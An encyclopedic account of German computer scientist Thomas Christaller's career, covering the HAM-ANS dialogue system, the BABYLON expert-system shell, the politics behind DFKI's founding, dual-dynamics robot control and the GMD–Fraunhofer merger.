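# Thomas Christaller: his career in German AI and robotics, and his public views

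## Who is Thomas Christaller, and what did he build in his first decade in AI?

Thomas Christaller (born 1949) is a German computer scientist who worked on language programs and expert systems in the 1980s and turned to robotics in the 1990s. An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field, such as gearbox repair, using knowledge supplied by specialists. From 1987 Christaller led the expert-systems group at the Gesellschaft für Mathematik und Datenverarbeitung (GMD), the German national research centre for computing. The group was the largest of its kind in West Germany outside industry, and leading it gave him a say in planning the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which opened in 1988. He later came to doubt that software alone could ever be intelligent.

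He studied mathematics, with physics and computer science, in Marburg and Bonn. The published outlines of his career don't give the years. The rest is easier to date, largely because the historian Jakob Tschandl interviewed him in 2021 for a chapter in Seising's *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023), a collection on the history of West German AI.

| Year | Step |
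|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Works on HAM-ANS, a German-language dialogue system, at the University of Hamburg |
| 1985 | Joins GMD at the start of the year as leader of the WEREX project |
| 1986 | Takes his doctorate in computer science at Hamburg |
| 1987 | Becomes head of GMD's expert-systems group |
| 1991 | Becomes professor of artificial intelligence at Bielefeld |
| 1998 | Becomes head of the institute for autonomous intelligent systems (AiS) in Sankt Augustin |
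| 2001 | AiS passes from GMD to the Fraunhofer Society, with Christaller still in charge |
| 2006 | AiS becomes part of a larger Fraunhofer institute, IAIS |

After taking the Bielefeld chair, Christaller continued to run his group at GMD through the 1990s. He was also spokesperson of a national research programme on teams of mobile robots, according to the German Research Foundation (DFG) project record *Professor Dr. Thomas Christaller*.

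### A program that answered questions in German

HAM-ANS, the Hamburg Application-oriented Natural Language System, took typed questions in colloquial German and gave typed answers in German. Christaller presented it at IJCAI, the main international AI conference, in Karlsruhe in 1983 with Wolfgang Hoeppner, Heinz Marburger, Katharina Morik, Bernhard Nebel, Mike O'Leary and Wolfgang Wahlster.

Other groups had already built language programs that could move from one subject to another. *Beyond Domain-Independence* (Hoeppner, Christaller and colleagues, 1983) explains that the Hamburg group wanted a single core program that would also work with different kinds of underlying system and in different kinds of conversation. They tried the core on three cases. In the first, it played a hotel manager taking a booking by telephone. In the second, it used the output of an image-analysis program to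 describe the traffic at a street crossing to someone who could not see it. In the third, it gave marine scientists access to a database of fishery expeditions in the South Atlantic and the Indian Ocean.

In the hotel case, a caller who had asked for a room with three beds wanted to know whether there was a lamp next to every bed. HAM-ANS first turned the question into a logical formula close to the German wording, then into a second formula that put "every bed" before "a lamp", which ruled out the reading in which a single lamp stands beside all the beds. It then repeatedly generated a nearby object and tested whether it was a lamp. For the first bed it found a chair, rejected it, and then found a lamp. It found no lamp by the second bed and one by the third. A strict program would have answered no. HAM-ANS replaced "every" with "almost every", dropped the words the caller did not need repeated,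 and replied: "Yes, next to almost every one."

Describing two out of three beds as "almost every" bed is generous, but it fits the hotel manager's role in this application, which was to sell the room.

The work took about 15 person-years over three years. The program had some 900 procedures and answered in 5 to 25 seconds on a PDP-10, a mainframe of the time, when nobody else was using the machine. Hoeppner and colleagues acknowledged that the expert system behind the hotel dialogue was rudimentary and that the grammar had no comparatives or superlatives, and they expected a long wait before ordinary users could have the program. The paper is good evidence that one core can serve three very different tasks, but weaker evidence that it could have handled a fourth, because they designed the core around these three from the start.

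It is hard to tell who did what, because the seven authors do not specify their individual contributions in the paper. *Wissensbasierter natürlichsprachlicher Zugang zu unterschiedlichen Diskursbereichen mit dem KI-System HAM-ANS* (Christaller, Von Hahn and colleagues, 1983), a German survey of the system, focuses especially on the parser, the part that works out the grammar of a sentence. Christaller's name comes first, but the order is alphabetical. His thesis is a better reason to connect him with parsing, because it starts from the type of grammar that the parser used.

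### Networks in a cascade

That type of grammar is the augmented transition network, or ATN, which the American computational linguist William Woods worked out around 1970. It consists of states connected by one-way arcs. Each arc has a label, and the program may follow it only if the next word fits. Some labels stand for a class of words, such as nouns. Others stand for a whole further network, so a noun phrase can be a single arc in the sentence network and be defined in a network of its own. The network is "augmented" with registers, which are small named stores, and with tests and actions that read and fill them.

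Take the sentence "The room has a lamp".

1. The first arc of the sentence network calls for a noun phrase, so the program jumps to the noun-phrase network. "The" fits the article arc there and "room" fits the noun arc.
2. The phrase is complete. The program returns to the sentence network and stores "the room", marked as singular, in the subject register.
3. "Has" fits the verb arc. A test compares verb and subject, and both are singular. ("The room have" would fail at this point.)
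4. The next arc calls the noun-phrase network again, and "a lamp" goes into the object register.
5. No words remain, and the program has reached a permitted end state. A last action assembles the registers into one structure: having, with the room as owner and the lamp as the thing owned.

If the program gets stuck, it goes back to its last choice and tries another arc.

In a cascade, each of these networks takes the output of the previous one as its input. The first network might only build phrases. As soon as it has built "the room", it passes the phrase to a second network, which has labels such as "place" and "furniture" on its arcs and starts work before the rest of the sentence arrives. "The lamp has a room" is grammatical, so the first network accepts it. The second has no arc for a lamp that owns a room, so it rejects the phrase, and the first must look for another reading. Keeping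 grammar and meaning in separate networks makes each easier to write, and a problem of meaning can still stop a bad analysis halfway through.

Christaller's doctoral thesis was *Die Entwicklung generischer Kontrollstrukturen aus kaskadierten ATNs* (1986), or "the development of generic control structures from cascaded ATNs". A control structure, such as a loop or an if-then branch, determines which part of a program runs next. A cascade has a more complex one, in which several processes each keep their own place, take turns, pass finished pieces forward, and back up when a later stage cannot use a piece. The pieces need not be words, and "generic" in the title suggests taking the pattern out of parsing so that programmers can use it for other things. The publication index *Thomas Christaller* also lists a 1983 paper of his on an object-oriented approach to complex control structures. In object-oriented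 programming, a program consists of units that hold their own data and send each other messages, which is a natural way to build the stages of a cascade.

The Hamburg group had learned the limits of ATNs by trying to use them to produce sentences as well as read them, an approach that looked elegant. But an ATN reads items in sequence, and the program's internal formulas were trees, so Hoeppner and colleagues dropped the idea and wrote a more direct method.

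### GMD and the gearbox

At the start of 1985 Christaller moved to GMD, which the federal government had set up in 1968 with headquarters at Schloss Birlinghoven, near Bonn. The research ministry paid 90 per cent of its basic funding, and the states where it had sites paid the rest. Applied mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists had the most influence there until 1981, when Norbert Szyperski, a business economist, took over. As Christaller remembered it in 2021, Szyperski toured American laboratories to learn what the hot topics were and came back wanting GMD to work on expert systems. Peter Hoschka, the institute head who agreed to host the work, was a political scientist. Tschandl, in Seising's volume, thinks it helped that neither man came from mathematical computer science, where influential people disliked AI. Dieter Bungers built up the group, which had ten researchers in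 1983.

Most expert systems of the period had two main parts. The knowledge base held facts and if-then rules from a human specialist, and the inference engine was a general program that drew conclusions from them. The engine could work forwards from known facts to the conclusions the rules allowed, or backwards from a suspected conclusion to the facts needed to support it. Because the two parts were separate, a developer could change the knowledge without changing the engine, and the program could explain a result by listing the rules it had applied.

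GMD's first test case was DEX.C3, which diagnosed faults in one type of automatic gearbox for customer service at Ford in Cologne. The program began with general questions and reasoned forwards from the answers to a list of suspects. It then reasoned backwards from the most promising suspect to check it, asking more questions and using the new answers in another round of forward reasoning. Users could also answer "probably" or "unknown". The program turned such answers into numbers called certainty factors, which did not follow the rules of probability theory.

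Jürgen Walther, a member of the group, concluded in 1985 that DEX.C3 asked the right questions at the right moment and reached correct diagnoses. He based this on the judgment of the gearbox expert who had helped build it. Walther left open whether the system would be of real use in customer service and whether it could help a layman match an expert.

### BABYLON

Walther also noticed that the rules made up only a small part of DEX.C3. Swap them for others, and the same machinery might assess credit risks. A program of this sort, with the machinery in place and the knowledge left out, is called a shell, and BABYLON was GMD's shell. The group believed that no single way of writing down knowledge would ever suit every problem, so BABYLON offered several. By the time of GMD's *The AI-Workbench BABYLON* (1992), a short description of version 2.2, there were four:

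- **Objects** describe things and their attributes. A particular gearbox is an instance of a general type and inherits the type's attributes, so nobody has to enter them again.
- **Rules** have an if-part and a then-part, and BABYLON could run them forwards or backwards.
- **Prolog** is a programming language based on logic. The user states facts and implications, and the system tries to prove a claim by working back from it to things it already has.
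- **Constraints** are relations that must hold between several values, such as A + B = C.

A constraint such as A + B = C can be used to compute any of its variables from the other two. Given A = 3 and B = 4, it yields C = 7. It can also narrow down a set of possibilities. If A is 1 or 2, B is 3 or 4, and C is 6 or 7, the only combination that satisfies it is A = 2, B = 4 and C = 6.

Each formalism had its own interpreter. The four interpreters communicated only through a fifth component, the metainterpreter, which identified the type of each expression and sent it to the right interpreter.

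An invented diagnosis shows how the parts work together. A gearbox object has three attributes: the oil put in (6 litres), the oil still there (4 litres) and the oil lost, which is unknown. A constraint requires that oil present plus oil lost equal oil put in, so the loss must be 2 litres. A rule in the knowledge base sets the suspected fault to "leaking seal" if the gearbox has lost oil and its seal is worn. The rule interpreter passes the first condition to the metainterpreter, which recognises a reference to an object and passes it on to the object interpreter. The object interpreter confirms that oil is missing. The second condition is a logical claim, so it goes to the Prolog interpreter, which finds the statement that a seal is worn if it is more than ten years old. The Prolog interpreter then requests the seal's age from the seal object through the metainterpreter. The seal is twelve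 years old, so the claim holds. The constraint interpreter checks that recording the suspected fault would contradict nothing, and then the object interpreter records it.

This arrangement made it easy to leave out an interpreter or add a new one, but some combinations remained impossible. A rule could use objects, Prolog and constraints, but an object could not start a Prolog proof or run a set of rules.

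BABYLON was only partly Christaller's work. It was under way before he arrived, and at that point it had three formalisms but no constraints. The constraint part came from CONSAT, a system that Hans-Werner Güsgen described in several papers. Franco di Primio, one of the leading developers, presented the metainterpreter in 1987 with a colleague, Wittur, and also described a small portable object system. Christaller published on BABYLON as a tool in 1985 and on its object-oriented design in 1986, so he contributed to the software as well as the management. His clearest contribution was WEREX, the project meant to bring BABYLON into use outside the laboratory.

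WEREX ran from August 1985 to December 1989 with up to 20 people and 11.3 million marks from the research ministry. Its partners included Siemens, the software house ADV/Orga and the universities of Erlangen and Munich. The main obstacle was LISP, the language in which the group had written BABYLON, because hardly anyone in German industry used it. The developers had also relied so heavily on the features of LISP machines, computers with special hardware for the language, that for a long time the prototype ran on nothing else. Christaller later admitted that the project had underestimated the work of making a portable version. The partners first had to learn LISP properly, and only one industrial partner ever managed to run the reference installation on a LISP machine, and then only for a time.

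By 1990 Christaller considered the main goal met. BABYLON ran on many kinds of computer and had about 60 installations, though mostly in research and development. Bungers had left GMD in 1987 to found a company to sell BABYLON, but he failed and came back. Volkswagen's software subsidiary VW-GEDAS then tried to sell it and also failed. Christaller suspected that BABYLON never fitted in with the software that companies already had. In 1992 GMD described version 2.2 as primarily a system for research, teaching and training.

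By then he had become slightly less enthusiastic about expert systems in general. In 1991 he discussed a survey that the journal *KI* had sent to 58 large German companies. The thirteen that replied gave their systems an average school mark of 2.5, where 1 is best and 6 is worst. They reckoned that a system paid for itself in two years on average, though he conceded that this figure rested on estimates and forecasts. He still argued that the technique had proved itself in practice, but thirteen replies are weak evidence for that. He was more convincing about what had gone wrong. Developers had not managed to automate the collection of knowledge, knowledge bases were awkward to maintain, and the systems connected badly with databases and design software. Nobody could build an expert system where knowledge was missing or could not be formalised.

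### Books, courses and a better LISP

Christaller edited the standard book on BABYLON with di Primio and Angi Voß. Addison-Wesley published it in German in 1989, in time for the CeBIT computer fair, and Academic Press published it in English in 1992. It starts with the basics of expert systems, then covers the formalisms and a long annotated example, and ends by describing the implementation in enough detail for a systems programmer to adapt it.

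Christaller worked with LISP throughout the decade. John McCarthy designed the language at MIT in 1958. LISP programs are lists that other programs can read and build, which makes it useful for creating new languages, such as the one for BABYLON's rules. Christaller published on LISP-based techniques for AI research as early as 1982. He taught introductions to LISP at the German AI spring schools, where researchers and students met for about a week of courses, and the texts appeared in the proceedings for 1986 and 1989. With Hein and Richter, he also edited *Künstliche Intelligenz, Theoretische Grundlagen und Anwendungsfelder* (1988), the volume on the 1985 and 1986 schools in Dassel.

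A 1992 article describes APPLY, a joint project to develop what the title calls a modern LISP suited to need. WEREX helps explain why he wanted one.

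## What part did he play in organising German AI research?

Christaller's clearest role in organising German AI was chairing a working group of researchers in 1986 that put its views to the research ministry, which was planning a national AI centre. The group belonged to the German computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), which had had an AI section since the mid-1970s. The centre opened in 1988 as DFKI and competed directly with GMD, where Christaller worked.

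### From newsletter to journal

In the 1970s many German professors of mathematics and computer science thought AI unscientific. In *Vom Schmuddelkind zum Fachbereich*, Bürckert and Furbach remember young researchers pursuing it as a hobby outside the university institutes. Hardly anyone took a doctorate under the name of AI. Bürckert and Furbach, who both later served as spokesmen for AI in GI, admit that their account is subjective.

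As they tell it, the organising began when Gerd Veenker, who worked on programs that prove theorems, arranged a workshop at the University of Bonn. The participants decided to found an AI section within the German Informatics Society (GI), which agreed at its annual conference the same year. GI placed the section under its committee for the "digital processing of continuous signals", which made some sense for research on images and speech but very little for Veenker's. GI now counts its AI conferences from a meeting in Dortmund on 7 October 1975, according to its *German Annual Conference on Artificial Intelligence (KI)* page.

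In its early years the annual workshop drew 50 to 80 people to conference houses in the countryside, where newcomers could argue with established researchers. An annual spring school began in 1982 because many universities taught too little AI, and Christaller taught his LISP courses there. In 1983 GI made the workshop one of its official conferences and gave AI its own committee. IJCAI was held in Karlsruhe the same year. By the 1990s AI had more than 5,000 members in GI, enough for a full division. The theoretical computer scientists, who had been Division 1, agreed to become Division 0.

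The section also had a newsletter, the *KI-Rundbrief* (KI is the German abbreviation for AI), which university researchers produced themselves. GMD's expert-systems group used it to introduce itself to the field in 1983. A year later it carried the research ministry's announcement of funding for joint projects between research institutes and companies. *The "KI-Rundbrief," Its Editors, and Its Community* (Pfau, Piel and colleagues, 2023) covers the newsletter's history from 1975 to 1987.

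A journal with a commercial publisher, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, then replaced the newsletter. Günter (2011) wrote in *Gasteditorial* that the journal's first issue had appeared 25 years earlier, which would be 1986, but a library record for *KI* at the Austrian Academy of Sciences dates the start of the printed journal to 1987. The later date fits better, because issue 45 of the newsletter came out in 1987 and the journal's 1988 issues are volume 2.

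Christaller (2011) also looked back on the change from newsletter to journal in *Der Übergang vom KI-Rundbrief zur KI-Zeitschrift*, a two-page piece for the anniversary issue. He was probably not one of the journal's main editors, though he may have helped in a smaller way. Günter presented the issue as containing pieces by all the main editors, including Claus Rollinger (1992 to 1998) and himself (1999 to 2009), but described Christaller's piece as a reader's letter giving a personal view of the founding. Christaller certainly wrote for both publications, and in 1986 he used the newsletter to tell his colleagues what the ministry had in mind.

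### The ministry's plan for an AI centre

In 1984 the federal government set aside about 200 million marks for research on knowledge processing and pattern recognition up to 1988. It funded several joint projects, including WEREX, which Christaller led at GMD. Before these projects ended, the ministry was preparing a different arrangement, in which companies and the state would jointly finance centres of excellence.

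A committee under Hans-Joachim Queisser had done the preparatory work in October 1985. It wanted researchers to spend three to ten years on a subject, and some of the large state research centres to change their subjects. Norbert Szyperski, the head of GMD, was a member.

Steffen Isensee, the ministry official responsible for AI, told researchers in 1986 that they would get a centre. Christaller and Katharina Morik, who had worked with him on HAM-ANS and was now also at GMD, urged their colleagues to use that year's workshop to develop their own proposals. GI set up a working group on the structure of AI and elected Christaller chairman. He was still only a project leader at GMD, so he got his seat in the talks through GI.

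Christaller and Morik went to the ministry on 27 August 1986. Jakob Tschandl, in Seising's volume, reconstructs the discussion mainly from reports researchers later published in the newsletter. The ministry would leave the research topics open but wanted to design the selection procedure. Work on the centre would begin in 1988, and after 10 to 15 years the ministry would give up its financial and legal responsibility. Isensee called this a *Sollbruchstelle*, an engineering term for a point designed to break. He explained that research subjects went out of date while the people hired to study them stayed on the payroll and could not be moved to other work. Tschandl suspects Isensee was thinking of GMD.

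The main quarrel was over fixed-term contracts. The ministry wanted staff to move on, ideally into companies, and take their knowledge with them, while the researchers wanted permanent posts so that they could plan their lives and concentrate on research. Christaller knew the ministry's model first-hand, because GMD's expert-systems group had always hired people only for the length of a project.

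The researchers also objected to the proposed subjects. They said that expert systems were not really a central field of AI and that deductive databases (databases that can draw conclusions from what they store) were marginal. The plan left out vision, robotics and knowledge representation, which they did consider central. These objections are surprising in a report by Christaller and Morik, since he was then running WEREX. Tschandl suggests that either most of the researchers did basic research and had little to do with expert systems, or they were trying to keep the centre from becoming too applied. The second explanation would better account for why Christaller put his name to the report, but neither he nor Morik is on record as saying so.

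They liked the idea of a centre that would bring the branches of AI together, and argued that it could do basic research for small and medium-sized companies that could not afford their own. But they worried that it would take too many researchers from the universities. They thought West Germany and West Berlin could not spare even 20 qualified researchers without harming teaching, so they wanted the centre to grow in stages.

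It is hard to say how much of this the ministry adopted. Tschandl thinks the chairmanship gave Christaller influence over the shape of the centre, but he identifies no feature of DFKI that came from the working group. The researchers cared most about how long a new institute would last, and the ministry kept to its view that the institute should have a limited life.

### A partner and a rival

DFKI opened in 1988 in Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken. GMD and two of its WEREX partners, Siemens and ADV/Orga, were founding shareholders. Christaller later credited WEREX with bringing ADV/Orga in.

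The new institute was awkward for GMD because the ministry had given DFKI the same job it expected GMD to do, working in the gap between basic research and finished products. DFKI also had companies among its owners from the start, something the ministry had been trying to achieve at GMD for years. At GMD's twentieth anniversary celebration in 1988, the research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, said that institutes tended to outlive their tasks and that founders should consider a possible end from the beginning. He named the new AI institute as an example of the cooperation he wanted.

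That September, Christaller welcomed the DFKI in *Die Gründung des DFKI aus der Sicht der GMD*, a one-page article in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that shows none of this tension (Christaller, 1988). He wrote that AI had so many unsolved problems that more people working on them could only be a good thing. He also pointed out that GMD had been doing AI research since 1982 and that professors in Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken already used BABYLON in some of their projects.

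He also said that GMD would next work on massively parallel computers, "assistant computers" and the "active book". The active book was the idea of Franco di Primio, who regarded an expert system as a new kind of text. It would ask readers questions and supply the passage they needed, so they would not have to find the right page themselves, as in an ordinary book. DFKI wanted to build an "intelligent specialist" with common sense as well as expert knowledge, which Christaller thought would go well with the assistant computer.

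This division of labour was unclear, since the assistant and the specialist sound like much the same machine, but a shareholder in DFKI could hardly have complained about it in public. In 1990, however, Isensee named TASSO, a project on assistance systems that could handle imprecise knowledge, as a concrete example of how the two institutes would work together. Christaller did not mention DFKI as a partner when he described the finished project in 1994.

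By then relations with the ministry had worsened. Bernd Reuse took over from Isensee in 1991. As Christaller remembered it, Reuse wanted to concentrate all federally funded AI research in West Germany at DFKI and to close the GMD group. Werner Gries, who stood two levels above Reuse in the ministry and became chairman of GMD's supervisory board that year, prevented the closure. But according to Christaller, the ministry stopped approving the group's applications, so he turned to companies and the European Community for money.

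He gave this account in a 2021 interview, thirty years after the event, and he had been on the losing side. According to Seising and Piel (2024), in *IGGI*, the interview was one of 46 that the research project behind the volume recorded with German AI researchers. Seising and Piel valued the interviews for memories that are seldom found in files, and used archives and published work to question those memories. However, Tschandl cites only this interview as evidence of Reuse's intentions.

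### What had the money bought?

In 1990 Christaller agreed with the coordinators of the joint projects, who all called their projects successful. By then the ministry had paid out 151 million marks, roughly half of it for knowledge-based systems. He explained that he was judging the projects by the changes in scientific and industrial infrastructure, not by individual results. Companies had heard of AI for the first time, learned about LISP and Prolog, and gone on to become shareholders or donors of the new AI centres. Tschandl remarks that Christaller was speaking more as a research politician than as a researcher.

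He had complaints too, mostly about the funding rules. In a project led by a research institute, the ministry paid 75 per cent if it classed the work as basic research and 50 per cent if it was more applied. The industrial partners had to pay the rest, so they favoured work that promised a profit. WEREX was meant to build general tools, and it was hard to predict what those would earn. He thought in retrospect that the partners should have studied the market at the outset and kept the study up to date. He also regretted the time they had lost turning the concept into applications.

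Christaller proposed that the coordinators of all the projects meet to compare their experience. The ministry showed little interest. He guessed that it had already moved on to DFKI as its new way of getting research into industry.

Meanwhile, after a political dispute over where AI research should go, the various governments had created several centres. Bavaria founded FORWISS, North Rhine-Westphalia set up a research network, and an institute for applied knowledge processing (FAW) opened in Ulm. All three joined with a Hamburg laboratory and GMD's AI division in the Arbeitsgemeinschaft der deutschen KI-Institute (AKI), the association of German AI institutes.

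In 1994 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little evaluated ten years of federal AI funding. It rated the building and preservation of research infrastructure as above average, but rated the transfer of results and application-related goals as below average and found the commercial use of the research unsatisfactory.

The consultants thus agreed with Christaller about the infrastructure, which was the standard he had chosen in 1990. But the ministry had also wanted practical results. It had concentrated on expert systems in 1984 because it expected them to prove useful in practice within a foreseeable time, and it had required every joint project to test its methods in prototype applications. BABYLON's failure on the market fits the evaluation's criticisms well.

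Reuse wrote for the ministry in the same special issue of *Künstliche Intelligenz* that published the findings. He described the task of the 1980s as supporting basic research and building infrastructure, and by that standard the programme had done very well. But it was a convenient standard to adopt afterwards, because the ministry had justified the money differently in 1984. Reuse wrote that future research goals would come primarily from the concrete needs of industry.

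Christaller contributed an overview of GMD's applied work to that issue, and the term "expert system" no longer appeared in the overview. One of the projects, MOBAL, dealt with access to a telecommunications network maintained by employees of several companies, each of whom was allowed to work only on certain components. MOBAL was supposed to analyse the existing database of permissions, derive general rules about who could do what, and correct rules that turned out to be wrong. It was still a prototype, and the French company Alcatel had not yet decided whether to introduce it throughout the firm.

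Tschandl records Christaller's posts at GMD and his chairmanship of the GI working group, but no public office such as a seat on the Wissenschaftsrat, which advises the federal and state governments on science. Tschandl mentions no honours either, though a history of expert systems would be unlikely to list them.

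## What did his institute in Sankt Augustin do, and what became of it?

The institute for autonomous intelligent systems (AiS) built mobile robots and the software that controlled them. Christaller ran it from 1998, first as part of GMD and from 2001 as part of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's main organisation for applied research. In 2006 Fraunhofer merged it with an institute for media communication, and the new institute worked mainly on data analysis.

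AiS grew out of GMD's AI division. In December 1997 Christaller still gave his address as FIT.KI, the AI unit of GMD's institute for applied information technology. The name AiS was in use by May 1999, when GMD invited the public to an art exhibition there through the science news service idw. That notice, *Innovative GMD-Robotik und Kunst* (1999), lists Christaller as the contact. Short biographies that have him leading the institute "since 2001" count from its move to Fraunhofer. GMD already described him as its head in idw's *Wissenschaftler diskutieren über Autonomie bei Menschen und Maschinen* (2000), which announced fortnightly talks on whether the robots of the day deserved to be called autonomous. He gave the opening talk.

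### Dual dynamics

The robots at AiS were behaviour-based. A behaviour-based robot has many simple behaviours, such as driving forward or turning left, each tied directly to the sensors. Its actions come from the way these behaviours interact, not from a central program that plans and gives orders. Rodney Brooks at MIT had made the approach well known in the 1980s. Its weakness was a lack of theory. Designers arranged behaviours in levels by intuition, and the more behaviours a robot had, the harder it became to see why it did something wrong.

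*Dual Dynamics* (Jaeger and Christaller, 1997), published in the journal *Artificial Life and Robotics* in 1998, offered a mathematical scheme for arranging them. Jaeger and Christaller started from the observation that animals behave differently at different times even when nothing around them has changed. Eagles attack gliders in the breeding season but at other times search for rising air alongside them, and they don't do anything halfway between the two. Jaeger and Christaller called such stable patterns "modes" and compared them to the phases of water, which stays liquid over a wide range of temperatures and then abruptly turns to steam. Mathematicians call such a sudden change a bifurcation. It happens when a slowly changing quantity, the control parameter, crosses a critical value.

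In dual dynamics, the behaviours at the bottom level are called elementary, and only they can drive the motors. Each consists of two systems of differential equations, which gave the scheme its name. The target dynamics works out what the motors should do:

dg/dt = G(g, α, I)

Here g is the list of motor targets, α is the behaviour's activation, and I is the input from sensors or from other behaviours on the same level. The activation runs from about 0 (fully inhibited) to about 1 (fully active). The activation dynamics governs it:

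dα/dt = A₁·T₁(α, g, I) + … + Aₘ·Tₘ(α, g, I) − k·α·(1 − A₁)²·…·(1 − Aₘ)²

A₁ to Aₘ are the activations of the behaviours one level up. Each T is a law that the designer writes for one mode. If A₁ is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, the behaviour follows T₁. If A₁ fades and A₂ rises, it follows T₂. The last term, in which k is a constant, lets the activation decay to zero when no higher behaviour is active.

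A third equation combines the two systems into a motor signal u:

du/dt = c·α·(g − z)

Here z is the estimated current state of the motors and c is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. The further the motors are from their targets, the stronger the signal, but an inhibited behaviour has almost no effect because its α is close to zero.

Higher-level behaviours have an activation but no target dynamics. The activation follows an equation of the same form, with control parameters supplied by the level above. The top level has no level above it, so its equation is dA/dt = T(A, I).

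As an invented example, a two-wheeled robot roams a hall at 10 centimetres a second. Its elementary behaviours are "drive forward", with a target of 10 for both wheels, and "turn left", with a target of −10 for the left wheel and 10 for the right. The behaviours above them are "roam", with activation R, and "avoid", with activation A.

1. While the way is clear, R is 1 and A is 0. For "turn left", the designer has chosen the law −10·α·(1 − α) under "roam" and +10·α·(1 − α) under "avoid". Leaving out the decay term, which is zero whenever either mode is fully active, the activation dynamics becomes dα/dt = 10·(A − R)·α·(1 − α). Since A − R is negative, α falls towards 0 and the robot drives straight on.
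2. A sensor detects a box a metre ahead. Over the next three seconds A rises to 1 and R falls to 0.
3. At the moment A overtakes R, the sign of the equation changes. Until then α was heading for 0, and now it heads for 1. There is no resting point in between, so the robot cannot settle into half turning and half driving on. This is the bifurcation. Once A has reached 1, α needs about 0.9 seconds to climb from 0.01 to 0.99. (The program has to keep it slightly above zero, because from exactly zero it would never rise.)
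4. "Drive forward" has the same two laws with the signs reversed, so it fades as "turn left" takes over.
5. The left wheel is still running at 10 and its new target is −10, a difference of −20. At an activation of 0.01 the correction was −0.2 times c, which hardly mattered. At 0.99 it is −19.8 times c, and the wheel slows and reverses.
6. When the robot has turned far enough for the sensor to read clear, A falls, R rises, and the two behaviours change places again.

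Obstacles fit the scheme slightly awkwardly, since higher levels are supposed to change more slowly than lower ones and a robot about to hit something cannot wait. A designer might prefer to connect the distance sensor directly to "turn left", which the rules allow. Jaeger and Christaller's own example involves slower changes. A "hungry" robot should turn left when it detects a charging station on that side. Once it has recharged and is ready to work, it should ignore the charging station and turn left for a job instead, so a different signal triggers the same movement.

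The scheme also gave designers two formal tests for sorting behaviours into levels. A behaviour is elementary if its target dynamics never bifurcate, and a behaviour belongs higher up if it works on a longer timescale. A higher level may send down only its activation, so it never specifies a particular action. Jaeger and Christaller called this an iron rule. They also said the elementary level would keep working if it were cut off from the levels above it. By their equation, this is true only if the higher activations stay frozen at their last values. If those activations drop to zero, the decay term switches off every elementary behaviour.

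They tried the scheme on the Black Knight, a small Lego robot at the AI laboratory of the Free University of Brussels (VUB). Robots there had to "survive" in an arena by fighting off "parasites" and recharging in time. They relied on simple light sensors, in light that ranged from direct morning sun to distant lamps at night. Jaeger took a week to write the control system, which had about 50 differential equations, and ten days to program it. Testing and fine-tuning, usually the longest part, took two more days. When the robot did something wrong, the fault in the equations was almost always easy to find.

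That is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Jaeger was new to practical robotics, as he and Christaller stressed, but he was a mathematician who had already written a manual for the method, *The dual dynamics design scheme for behavior-based robots* (Jaeger, 1996). Nobody built the same robot by another method for comparison, and they gave no figures for how well the Black Knight survived. They did acknowledge that the scheme organises behaviours but gives little help in designing any one of them, and that its equations can handle only a few input variables, which rules out video.

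Jaeger was the main developer, judging by the earlier manual and the fact that he did the design and programming. Christaller's contribution is harder to identify, but as head of the institute he could assign more people to the work. At RoboCup 1999, he and eleven GMD colleagues presented a design tool that turned the equations directly into robot code, described in *Behavior Engineering with "Dual Dynamics" Models and Design Tools* (Bredenfeld, Christaller and colleagues).

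Jaeger and Christaller also wanted to add planning, which behaviour-based robots were bad at. They proposed using the history of the activations as the robot's memory. If "follow wall" has been active for a while and "turn left" then rises and falls, the robot has probably passed a corner. The publication index *Thomas Christaller* lists a 2001 paper of his on extracting facts about a situation from such histories. After the move to Fraunhofer, Kobialka and Jaeger (2003) were still working on the method there, now for robots that had to keep moving at speed despite unreliable sensors.

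### Sewers and collapsed buildings

The institute also wanted robots for places people can't easily reach. In 1997 Christaller published on LAOKOON, a German abbreviation for "adaptive autonomous cooperating sewer robots". In 2000 he co-wrote a conference paper on a robot snake for inspecting broken buildings.

A sewer is dark and dirty but easy to navigate, since a robot in a pipe can only go forwards or back until it reaches a junction. The hard part is working without a cable, because the robot then has to make its own decisions. Rubble has no level floor or obvious route. A long, thin, jointed body can get into gaps that would stop a robot on wheels, but it is harder to control. One reason may be that it needs more of the elementary behaviours used in dual dynamics. Turning left on a flat floor can be a single behaviour, because the manoeuvre is always the same. Jaeger and Christaller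 expected that a walking machine on varied ground would need a separate behaviour for each way of turning, and a snake robot in rubble would surely have the same problem.

The institute's work on sewer inspection got closer to the market. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Jahresbericht 2005/2006*, the first annual report of the merged institute, lists MAKROplus in its catalogue of products and innovations. MAKROplus is an autonomous robot for surveying sewers and analysing the waste water, aimed at local authorities, utilities and the chemical industry. The catalogue gives no trial results. It also lists a 3D laser scanner for civil protection and disaster relief, but no snake robot.

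### The merger with Fraunhofer

AiS had been a separate institute for about two years when the merger negotiations began to go badly. In March 2000 the Bonn daily *General-Anzeiger* ran an article by Lutz Feierabend headlined *Aus der Fusion ist eine feindliche Übernahme geworden* ("The merger has become a hostile takeover") (Feierabend, 2000). According to the subheading, the plan had little support in Sankt Augustin and there was one crisis meeting after another at Schloss Birlinghoven. Uwe Thomas, the state secretary at the research ministry, replied in the same day's paper with *Überflüssige Missverständnisse* ("Superfluous misunderstandings") (Thomas, 2000).

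The public argument for the merger was about speed and scale. In April GMD invited journalists to a briefing with its chairman, Dennis Tsichritzis, and argued in the invitation on idw that rapid change in information technology had put German research under enormous pressure to innovate. Fraunhofer's president, Hans-Jürgen Warnecke, later called the merger the most effective way to use scarce resources, above all qualified staff (Brookman, 2001, *Germany creates IT research superpower*).

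"Hostile takeover" suggests a reasonable fear of losing control. Fraunhofer, a much larger organisation that financed research differently, was to absorb GMD and its eight institutes. GMD had relied on basic public funding, while Fraunhofer brought in about two-thirds of its money through contracts with industry and publicly funded projects. A GMD researcher with a long-term question and no customer therefore had more to lose than Fraunhofer did. This is an inference from how the two were funded, since the headlines show that people were angry but not exactly what they objected to.

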